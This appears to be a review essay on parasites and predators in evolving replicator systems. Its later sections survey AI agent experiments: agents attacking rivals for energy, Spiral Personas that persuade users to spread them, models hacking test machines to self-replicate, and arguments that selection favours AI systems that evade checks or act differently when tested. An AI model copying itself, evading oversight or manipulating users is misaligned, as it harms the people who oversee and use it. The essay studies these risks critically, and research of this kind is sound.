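With K = 100, e = 9, no defence and no parasites, the copiers settle at 90 and die out if their number falls below 10. At 90, each copier produces 90 × 0.1 = 9 copies per unit of time, which exactly replaces deaths. If the copiers copy a parasite twice as fast as themselves, they make 18 copies per parasite per unit of time while 9 die, so the parasite spreads.

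The defence keeps parasites out only if:

(1 + D) / (1 + α·D) > q

With α = 0.1 and q = 2, D must exceed 1.25, which slows the copiers' own reproduction by about 11%. The left side can never exceed 1/α, so with α = 0.1 no defence would stop a parasite that gets copied more than ten times as fast as the copiers. Once a defence has eliminated the parasites, copiers without it reproduce faster and replace those that have it.

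Koonin and colleagues assumed that the tag is separable from the instructions, that shorter sequences copy faster, that resources are limited and that small mutations can loosen the check. But strict copiers would not copy a mutant with a looser check, so the mutant could spread only by copying itself or by meeting another like it. Spreading this way is easy for an organism that copies itself, but much harder where programs copy each other.

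In his published review, Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary argument but rejected the physics behind it. Koonin and colleagues had reasoned that every defence must burden the replicator that carries it, because erasing information always uses at least a certain amount of energy. Van Nimwegen replied that replicators use energy all the time and that evolution need not minimise it. Koonin and colleagues answered that the burden matters when resources are limited, but changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places, including the title.

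The argument works without the physics, provided that defences reduce fitness enough for selection to act against them. Koonin and colleagues have better evidence for that from microbes, which lose defence genes significantly more often than other genes. Van Nimwegen also suggested that some perfectly defended replicators might live stably alongside poorly defended mutants on which the parasites survive.

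### Waves and compartments

Parasites are less destructive when they can reach only some of the copiers. Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a surface, where molecules interact only with their neighbours. According to *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information*, hypercycles with five or more members formed rotating spiral waves, which prevented global extinction and resisted parasites.

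In the long run, all the molecules in a spiral descend from those at its core. A parasite that arises in an outer arm is therefore unlikely to last, however fast it multiplies there. By the same reasoning, a parasite at the core would be far more dangerous. Spirals also compete for space, and faster-rotating spirals displace slower ones. This can favour molecules that decay sooner, which selection among individual molecules would not.

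Simple copiers and parasites form waves as well. Copiers spread into empty space, parasites multiply behind them, and both die out at the rear, which leaves space for the next wave.

Compartments separate copiers from parasites more directly. If parasites are scattered at random among droplets, with an average of one per droplet, about 37% of the droplets contain none, and copiers there multiply undisturbed. Takeuchi and Hogeweg, in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, compared the two mechanisms as forms of selection between groups, where the groups are either waves that form by themselves or enclosed vesicles.

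*Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* tested compartments in a model where a cell's growth depends on the genes inside it. At the start, a quarter of all gene copies were parasites, which replicated 50% faster than the useful genes. Cells that happened to inherit fewer parasites left more descendants. The parasites began to decline in the second generation and had practically vanished after about 16 generations. This result depends on parasites harming their own cell, and would not apply if they could move freely between cells.

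### RNA in droplets

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan has watched parasites and hosts evolve in the laboratory. The host is an RNA molecule of about 2,040 units that carries the code for part of an RNA-copying enzyme. Ingredients from the bacterium *E. coli* build the enzyme from this code. Parasites lack some or all of the code and rely on the hosts' enzymes.

In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020), Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues started with identical hosts in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. Every five hours, for 120 rounds, they replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split.

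A parasite of about 220 units appeared within two rounds. At first the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell fairly regularly, with more parasites than hosts. From about round 35, hosts became more common and the cycles less regular. Parasites of about 1,000 and 500 units appeared later.

The researchers paired hosts and parasites from different rounds to test whether the hosts had adapted. Against a parasite from round 13, the original host did not double, while the parasite multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold against the same parasite, which hardly replicated.

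Some new parasites descended from the short one, whose lineage collected 18 mutations that the corresponding part of the host never had. Others arose through new deletions in the hosts of the time, so they inherited those hosts' changes.

*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) extends the experiment to round 240, by which point three host lineages and two parasite lineages were present. Until about round 190, a host lineage's share could swing between undetectable and nearly 100%. For about the last 50 rounds, all five lineages coexisted fairly steadily.

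The five lineages had come to depend on each other in different ways. One host's enzyme could copy all five. One parasite used only that enzyme. The other could use all three hosts' enzymes, but less efficiently. When the researchers restarted the experiment with one representative of each lineage, four lasted at least 22 rounds and the third host soon disappeared, so the coexistence of all five may have depended on variation within the lineages, which the restarted mixture lacked.

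Two further runs produced similar diversity and coexistence with different mutations, but they are not fully independent because they started from the mixture at round 76. Fifty steady rounds is also a short time. The researchers supplied fresh ingredients throughout, so a crash could not exhaust the environment.

The droplets were only temporary compartments, since stirring mixed their contents after every round. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* makes this point about a later experiment of the same design. Parasites and hosts can evidently persist together without permanent compartments.

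### Stringmol on a grid

In early versions of Stringmol, where any program could meet any other, parasites soon wiped out populations. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* repeated the experiment on a grid, where programs could bind only to their neighbours. Twelve of the 20 runs still went extinct, many of them early, before waves of copiers and parasites had formed. The other eight survived for two million time steps.

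In the surviving runs, the copiers evolved to work more slowly. Before copying its partner, a program overwrote itself with its own code. This left the program unchanged unless an error occurred, but it added the same delay to every copy, including copies of parasites.

If copying takes one step per instruction, a 20-instruction parasite is copied 3.25 times as fast as a 65-instruction copier. If the copier first spends 65 steps overwriting itself, copying takes 130 steps for the copier and 85 for the parasite, so the parasite is copied only about 1.5 times as fast. Copying more slowly is worthwhile only when parasites are present. The extra writing also roughly doubled the mutation rate.

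Programs also changed how they bound to each other, so that parasites could waste time binding to other parasites. In the most closely examined run, programs also evolved a self-recognition check. The copier handed control to its partner partway through, and copying continued only if the partner had the code to hand control back. Short parasites lacked this code and stayed stuck in useless reactions.

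New parasites soon arose as mutants of the copiers, and they could pass the check because they had inherited the necessary code. Copiers then added further checks. At one point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic, and the remaining parasites had to carry so much code that they were barely shorter than the copiers.

When parasites were rare, the copiers lost their elaborate checks, and parasites returned. This sequence follows from Koonin's argument and is good evidence that the argument can hold in an evolving system, although the detailed history comes from one run.

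The surviving communities also grew more diverse and filled more of the grid. In some runs, pairs of programs could copy each other but not their own kind, forming a two-member hypercycle. Because these findings come only from communities that survived, they may overstate how much novelty parasites usually produce and understate how deadly they usually are.

### When stealing costs energy

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether programs would evolve to rob each other. The simulation started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes and run as Z80 machine code. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy, up to a total of 255, and the simulator joined programs in pairs to form rings of 64 bytes. Both programs in a pair ran at once, each with its own processor. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy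 was more likely to run the next instruction.

As in the earlier Z80 soups, programs reproduced by overwriting their partners. The STEAL instruction let a program take energy from its partner, with 20% of that energy lost in the transfer.

The table shows what one program gains or loses in an encounter if copying uses 11 units, about the minimum possible, and a theft takes 16.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
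|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program ends up with more energy if it steals, whether or not its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. In standard models of this dilemma, thieves take over a well-mixed population whose members cannot remember past encounters.

In the experiment, programs evolved to copy themselves and seldom stole, even when the simulator paired them at random. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the energy that stealing destroys. A pair with little energy runs slowly and may stop before either program finishes copying. Programs that do not steal can save energy from round to round, which lets them act faster in later encounters. In one recorded encounter, such a program overwrote a thief's STEAL instruction while the thief was still running.

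The researchers calculated when a thief that steals with every write would run out of energy before finishing its copy:

2ε < L·(1 + (1 − α)·δ)

Here ε is the energy supplied to each program, L is the number of writes, α is the efficiency of stealing and δ is the amount taken per theft. With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, the limit is about 17 units per theft. In trials without mutation, thieves started as 1% of the population and stayed below 20%. They did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16, which fits the formula.

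A wider test fits the formula less well. The researchers tried four efficiencies and six sizes of theft, with a version of STEAL that mutation could produce more easily. At an efficiency of 25%, the formula puts the limit below 5 units, so five of the six sizes should have starved the thieves. Yet thieves averaged 21% of the population at that efficiency, about the same as at 95%. Real thieves do not have to steal with every write, so they can avoid starving. Wasted energy is therefore only part of the explanation, as Jha and colleagues also concluded.

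They also studied a simpler model of 1,000 agents that either cooperate or steal, in which energy decides which agent in a pair overwrites the other. If the agents interact first and their energy afterwards decides who reproduces, thieves take over, because the energy they have just stolen helps them win. If energy before the interaction decides instead, cooperators take over. Cooperators also win when reproduction comes first, because both agents in the pair are then identical and a thief can steal only from its own copy.

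The payoffs were the same in all three cases, so the timing of reproduction alone reversed the outcome. When the timing could evolve too, cooperators took over wherever mutual stealing reduced the total energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even where mutual stealing increased it. This is strong evidence that timing can matter, but the machine-code programs followed none of these fixed orders, so it is uncertain how much timing explains their behaviour.

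When the energy supply varied from place to place, well-mixed populations remained simple and held little energy. Populations that interacted only with neighbours evolved complex copiers in the richer areas, which then spread to the poorer ones. The researchers call the well-mixed result a collapse, but it was a collapse in complexity and energy, not numbers, because the simulator kept the number of programs fixed.

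Stealing did become common in one control experiment, where programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, the richer program always ran first, and each theft took a fixed 16 units. When the simulator instead chose at random which program ran first, few programs stole. Whether theft stays rare in a world with a STEAL instruction therefore depends on the world's other rules.

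"Cooperation" may be a misleading word for not stealing, because programs that did not steal still reproduced by destroying their partners. In the researchers' mathematical model, the new copy inherits all the energy its victim had left, whereas STEAL wastes a fifth of whatever it takes. Not stealing may therefore be partly a more efficient way to feed on others. The experiment also cannot show whether theft would arise without a special instruction, because the researchers built stealing into the world.

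### Conditions that favour persistence

Limited contact between replicators has the broadest support, because it helped in simulated chemistry, machine code and real molecules. In *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell*, DNA replicators went extinct in an undivided solution, probably because of parasites, but evolved within ten rounds inside compartments. A network that lets programs copy themselves to any machine would remove much of this protection, unless the machines keep outsiders from running code.

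Communities are also more stable when parasites gain only a small advantage from dropping their copying code. Stringmol's copiers achieved this by adding a fixed delay. In the spatial model in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (Colizzi and Hogeweg, 2016), parasites evolved to be weaker when copying took longer. Strong parasites could also indirectly favour better copiers, so a community does not always do best with the mildest parasites.

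Hyper-parasites may protect hosts even without compartments. In the model of *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks*, hyper-parasites that bind specifically to parasites let the host survive, and all three come to depend on each other. Tierra's hyper-parasites instead drove the parasites extinct.

The size of the grid probably matters as well. A grid protects copiers only if some of them are far enough from the parasites to start a new wave, and parasites may fill a small grid before that happens. Stringmol's 12 extinctions show that limiting contact to neighbours does not guarantee survival.

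## Experiments with AI agents that compete for resources

The programs in Stringmol and the Z80 soups were a few dozen instructions long and changed only through random errors. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model rewrote the competitors, but they were still short programs. Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents compete with each other. An agent reads a description of its situation and reasons about it in words, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that kills a rival may have found that killing gives it an advantage, or it may be repeating what characters do in the stories it was trained on.

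### A market in arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 20 agents over 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request.

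Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, each token of output cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The simulator then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent with 1,000 units.

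The agents had no information about prices or bankruptcies, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan. The population could change only through which prompts survived or how the model rewrote them. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a control without money, in which the simulator replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

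| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost 500 | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Each token costs 1 | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The token market made agents much worse at arithmetic, although the rules did not reward wrong answers. Selection favoured short answers, which left no room to work out the sum. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the control, so it came from the model and not from the market.

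Accuracy also rose in the control, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model may still tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome that tendency, while in the other market the tendency may have caused part of the improvement. Accuracy in that other market still ended significantly above the control, but token use did not.

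Traits can also decay when nothing selects for them. In one of Hintze's lineages of tiny models, selection acted only on copying, and 26 of the 100 facts stored in the genome had mutated after 300 steps. The loss of accuracy in the market had a different cause, because accuracy did not decay in the control, where nothing selected for it either.

Where wrong answers cost 500, an agent breaks even at 80% accuracy. The average agent was well above that by the end, so that population could support itself. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average agent was still using 160 in the last round. That population was losing money as a whole and lasted because every newcomer brought 1,000 units.

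Selection was nevertheless strong. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

No agent could affect another's balance, so there could be no parasites or predators. The agents competed only for the 20 places and the chance to be a parent. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to people trying out different prompts, dropping the ones that do badly and copying the ones that do well. They used one model and tuned several settings in a pilot, so it is uncertain how easily other models would evolve this way.

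*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users, each with an assistant that has two "genes", its language model and its attitude. Users tend to copy assistants that do better than their own, and each gene has a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. No type took over completely, and the population kept fluctuating around a typical mixture of types.

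### Sharing and killing on a grid

In Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, agents followed fixed rules to gather resources on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, replaced the rules with language models. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 from each energy source, and died when its energy ran out. It could also give energy to nearby agents, kill one and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The prompt described these options but set no goal.

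When energy was plentiful and agents could neither share nor attack, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. This growth made the experiment so expensive that the researchers tried it with only one model, and they capped the population at 60 in later runs. In those runs, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce.

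In the harshest test, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with attacks: usual prompt | Trials with attacks: "game" prompt | Trials with sharing: usual prompt | Trials with sharing: "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
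| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. In that case, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap that wide in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

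Masumori and Ikegami took the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that the attacks had reflected a survival instinct. The drop fits at least as well with the view that the model was acting out a familiar story. Two starving strangers with only one way to survive is a common plot, and the attacks fell after a single added sentence presented the scene as a game. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Another agent's notes mentioned "colony viability", although the prompt didn't mention a colony. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

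Some models also avoided danger at the expense of a task. When the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure, GPT-4o always headed for it if the path was safe, but in only a third of trials if the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always headed for it in both cases.

An agent that kills another for its energy is a predator by definition, whatever made it attack. In the harshest test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and an offspring required 150, so a kill could only postpone the killer's death. In the larger worlds a killer could have reproduced, but the study describes no mutation. If every child had the same model and instructions as its parent, a tendency to attack could not spread by selection.

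*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulated societies that the startup Emergence AI ran in May 2026, four with a single kind of model each and one with a mixture. Agents needed energy, which they could earn by socialising and exploring, according to IFLScience. They also had tools for theft and arson. Gizmodo reported that the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. All ten agents running on an OpenAI model died within a week because they neglected the tasks that kept them alive. The press accounts describe deaths but no births, so these societies could not evolve, and a single run of each is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

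### Agents that had to earn their keep

Spore.fun had AI agents compete in real markets. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a computing service that runs on cryptocurrency, launched it in December 2024 with the rule that only AI may create AI. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using blockchain records, two interviews with developers and 17,214 social media posts by the first agent.

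Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, the platform's code created a child with a randomly altered copy of the parent's settings, such as how often to post. An agent that did not reach that target within a set time, for example 14 days, had to delete itself.

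The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the family reached a fifth generation, with 13 descendants in all. By May 2025 only the first agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Snipers, traders who were sometimes bots, caused much of the damage. They watched the wallets that paid for new agents and bought up each new agent's tokens as soon as they went on sale, which drove off ordinary buyers. After losing the first launches this way, the project spread its funds over seven candidate launches and kept the one that snipers had bought into least, but legitimate buyers complained. In the next version, an agent tried launches one at a time, abandoned any that looked suspicious, and announced the address only when the buying looked normal.

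Hu and Rong compare this arms race to Tierra's. In Tierra both sides evolved, whereas Spore.fun's developers wrote the defences and put them into the next generation. The snipers nearly fit the definition of a predator, because they profited from purchases that could kill a newborn agent. But they targeted new tokens of every kind, so they did not depend on Spore.fun's agents as a predator depends on its prey.

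People also steered the experiment in other ways. The developers had a kill switch, and X limited how much an agent could post and could suspend its account. Most importantly, human speculators largely decided which agents could reproduce. They put a lot of money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens went on sale, before the agents' behaviour could have made much difference. If success depended mainly on market sentiment, selection on the inherited settings must have been weak, and 13 descendants are too few to detect weak selection.

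The clearest difference between agents came from memory rather than mutation. Adam and Eve had identical settings but had stored different conversations. When a developer proposed adding people's suggestions to their children's settings, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote up separate rules for the two families. Memory also let outsiders interfere. Hostile users did this by repeating an insult until the agent began to use it.

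In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without reproduction. They gave six agents memory, internet access and a fixed budget of $600, and treated an empty budget as death. They also removed a standard instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life. None of the agents earned enough to keep going on that budget, so about halfway through the twelve weeks the researchers began giving them an allowance of $15 a day. The only income an agent earned by itself was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays.

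The researchers blame both the agents, which were much better at solving set tasks than at finding useful ones on their own, and an internet that requires phone numbers and human identities. The researchers also helped the agents a great deal by opening accounts, repairing failures and building tools the agents asked for.

The agents developed something like an immune defence. One agent accepted a login key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact, and when one exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others received the warning. The defence was learned and spread between agents, but they had no offspring, so it had no lineage to protect.

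COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes Automaton, a 2026 project whose developers say it earns the money it needs to keep running, improves itself and replicates. Their description does not show that it has done any of these things.

### Personas that spread through users

A possible parasite appeared outside any experiment. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by Adele Lopez, described chatbot characters that persuaded their users to help spread them. Lopez called them Spiral Personas because they shared an obsession with spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Nearly all the cases began in ChatGPT, mostly with GPT-4o, and their number jumped in April 2025.

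Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chat. They also posted "spores", stored descriptions that could revive a particular character, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the later ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

Lopez uses "parasite" only for personas that harm their users, mainly by feeding them false beliefs, and thinks most of the personas do. The definition used for digital organisms depends on what gets copied and whose machinery copies it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text and that the persona is more like a symptom. The pattern relies on a model to express it and a person to post it, as a virus relies on a cell. It is a borderline parasite because the people and models that copy it do not have fewer offspring as a result.

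It is also uncertain how much copying takes place. GPT-4o often produced such characters without a seed, and cases jumped soon after the model was updated on 27 March, so many similar personas could have arisen from it separately. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that the persona starts a project, such as spreading prompts, in about 30% of cases. For the pattern to grow by copying alone, each project would have to cause more than three new cases on average. The true share may be lower than 30%, because Lopez found the cases by reading public accounts, mainly on Reddit, which would miss people who kept their conversations private.

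*Persona Parasitology* makes predictions that could settle whether selection is at work. A pattern that spreads through a long private relationship should evolve to do little harm, because it needs a user who can continue the relationship. One that spreads through public posts, and so into the training data of later models, can do more harm and still spread. According to the essay, distinct strains should have appeared for different routes of spread by late 2026, and if the personas still look much alike, selection is probably weak. One reader of Lopez's essay sensibly added that any such account should explain why people choose to pass these texts on.

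### Copying to another machine

The agents and personas in these cases had something or someone else to copy them.

| Case | What is copied | Who or what copies it | What varies | What ends it | Parasite or predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | Simulator | Wording | Bankruptcy | Neither |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Agent | Simulator, when the agent asks | No mutation described | Lack of energy, or attack | Predators |
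| Spore.fun | Settings | Platform's code | Settings, and memories after birth | Missed target, or developers | Snipers resemble predators |
| Masumori and colleagues | Nothing | Nobody | Memories | Empty budget | Neither |
| Spiral Personas | Text pattern | Users and chatbots | Wording | Users stop, or the model changes | Borderline parasite |

Other researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems did so without being explicitly told to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models broke into vulnerable test machines and set up working copies of themselves there. A successful copy could then make another. The published model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4.

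The 81% success rate would not carry over to later generations, because Opus 4.6 was copying Qwen's weights and not its own, so the new copy would succeed at Qwen's rate. If each copy could make two attempts before somebody shut it down, Opus 4.6 would leave 1.6 copies on average, but a copy running on Qwen3.6-27B would leave only about 0.7, and the line would die out.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express the same condition as a growth equation:

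τ·dN/dt = N·(κ·q − μ)

When an active agent tries to add more agents, it succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents. In the time an average attempt takes, a fraction μ of the agents run out of money, lose access or get shut down. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. If κ = 2 and μ = 0.4, agents that succeed 10% of the time add an average of 0.2 agents per attempt, but 40% of agents drop out, so the population shrinks by a fifth during each attempt.

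Cooperation could change this. Suppose N agents work together on each attempt, a success adds two agents per member, and the chance of failure is 0.9·N^(−0.05). One agent alone succeeds 10% of the time, but eleven succeed just over 20% of the time, which is the break-even rate. Groups would therefore shrink unless they had at least eleven members, even though the members of a larger group are no more capable individually. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Programs that can be copied only when they meet another program of the same kind have a similar threshold.

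Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger and larger groups in controlled conditions, because a large group may survive even if a small one dies out. Their model leaves out the limits a growing population would meet, such as a shortage of vulnerable machines and a greater chance that defenders notice it. It also keeps the mixture of agents fixed, so the population can grow but cannot evolve.

Müller and colleagues consider the danger urgent but agree that the copying seen in tests is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Unlike exact copies of a model's weights, the Python genomes that Hintze tested do vary. Five of nine leading models could write a working genome, as could two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of 18 smaller models could.

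But the model that Hintze reproduced by training a new one on its output was 45 times smaller than the smallest model that could write such a genome. Even at that size, producing 100 fairly good copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze thinks a more likely route is for a model to copy its weights exactly, then train the copy on a body of text that it also passes on, with changes. Hintze knew of nobody who had tested this.

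## Would AI systems in the world form such an ecology?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built a world and let programs evolve in it. The AI systems that people use run on computers with owners, and those owners can choose which systems to copy. The argument that AI will form an ecology anyway has five premises:

1. People or programs copy AI systems, and the copies inherit differences.
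2. The copies compete for limited computing power, money or users.
3. The environment, not people, determines which systems leave copies.
4. Selection then favours systems that exploit others.
5. Defences do not keep the result tolerable for humans.

Inherited differences, scarcity and selection by the environment are enough for AI systems to evolve without human control. Parasites and predators will appear only if exploiting other systems also helps a system replicate, and the ecology will endanger people only if human defences fail.

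Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, derives most of these premises from ordinary competition between companies. A company that checks every decision its AI agent makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so companies will drop the checks after months without an error. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. When breaking the law is profitable, the second agent does better, and other companies copy it. Nobody has to intend this, and a careful developer cannot prevent it alone.

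Writing in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw on biology to describe two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems compete in an open environment and people lose control. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

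They do not think breeding AI is safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which do not help a cow escape, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. A replicator can also be dangerous without being intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

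### Copies that inherit differences

Hendrycks needs only a weak form of inheritance. He relies on the Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average value of some trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / w̄

Here z is a system's value for the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The remaining term averages the changes between systems and their successors, such as those a developer makes on purpose. The equation applies even if systems do not copy themselves.

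AI already meets this standard. Even a company that trains a new model from scratch reuses data, designs and methods from earlier models. People also merge models and exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can meet the minimal conditions and still work very differently from evolution in the wild. Developers borrow freely from competitors and make large, planned changes, so lines of descent become tangled and natural selection explains less of what happens.

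Populations can still adapt when their descent is tangled. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), writes that Müller and colleagues expect a language model to find and add code it needs in a similar way. Selection can then act on the parts that move between systems. An adapter or a piece of a prompt could spread through many unrelated agents, and it would be a parasite if it made those agents less likely to be reused.

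The premise is weaker for systems that copy themselves. Replying to Boudry in July, Müller and colleagues cite self-copying in tests as a sign that the threat is near. But those systems made exact copies, while most inherited variation comes from people or from programs that people supervise. AI systems also depend on people for hardware and electricity. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the April paper itself lists self-maintenance as a threshold that AI has not crossed.

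### Competition for limited resources

AI systems clearly compete. Hendrycks compares them to web browsers, where competition eliminated one design and spread another. Internet Explorer lost its users to faster browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Building more computers would only postpone scarcity for a program that copied itself freely. Suppose a program occupies a millionth of the world's processors and doubles every week, while the number of processors doubles every year. The program would fill them all after about 20 weeks.

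The HUN-REN centre concludes that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. This follows only if the system can take resources without their owners' consent. A program that rented its processors could grow only as fast as its income. Owners could also refuse to rent to it, though an owner who was making money might keep renting to it.

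### Breeding and going feral

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this test, most house cats are only partly domesticated, because they choose their own mates. A population that regains control of its reproduction "goes feral". Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. Developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw, so AI is domesticated.

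Domestication can favour the opposite of selfishness. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became docile. This process satisfies all of Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection. His conclusion that selection will make AI selfish therefore depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce. This is a serious gap in his argument, because most of his examples involve companies that make that choice.

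Müller and colleagues answer that nobody controls copying centrally. Anyone can modify a published model, and different people may select for engagement, for avoiding filters or for skill at attacking others. Boudry responds that this is breeding by many people, as farmers did with crops and dogs for most of history. He thinks varied preferences make a single selfish type less likely to take over.

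They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite them and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving programming problems. He is right about this system, since the number of descendants an agent has depends mainly on its test scores.

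It does not follow that people control which traits spread. They can select only for or against what they notice. Suppose exploitative agents earn 20% more than honest ones and would therefore leave 1.2 copies for each copy an honest agent leaves. If people notice a fraction d of the exploitative agents and refuse to copy them, the rest leave an average of:

1.2 × (1 − d)

This is below 1 only if d is more than one sixth. If a tenth of the agents are exploitative and people notice none of them, their share grows to 11.8% in one generation. If people notice a quarter of them, it falls to 9.1%. Imperfect checks can therefore be enough when exploitation brings a small advantage. If exploitation made agents ten times as successful, people would have to catch more than 90% of them.

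People may also catch a smaller fraction of the agents over time, because the agents that escape notice are the ones that leave copies. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Boudry and Friederich object that the argument is circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its motives from its breeders.

The Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues is a counterexample, because some programs in it evolved to save processor time only during tests, although they had no motives to hide. But the programs also copied themselves, so the breeders only partly controlled the soup.

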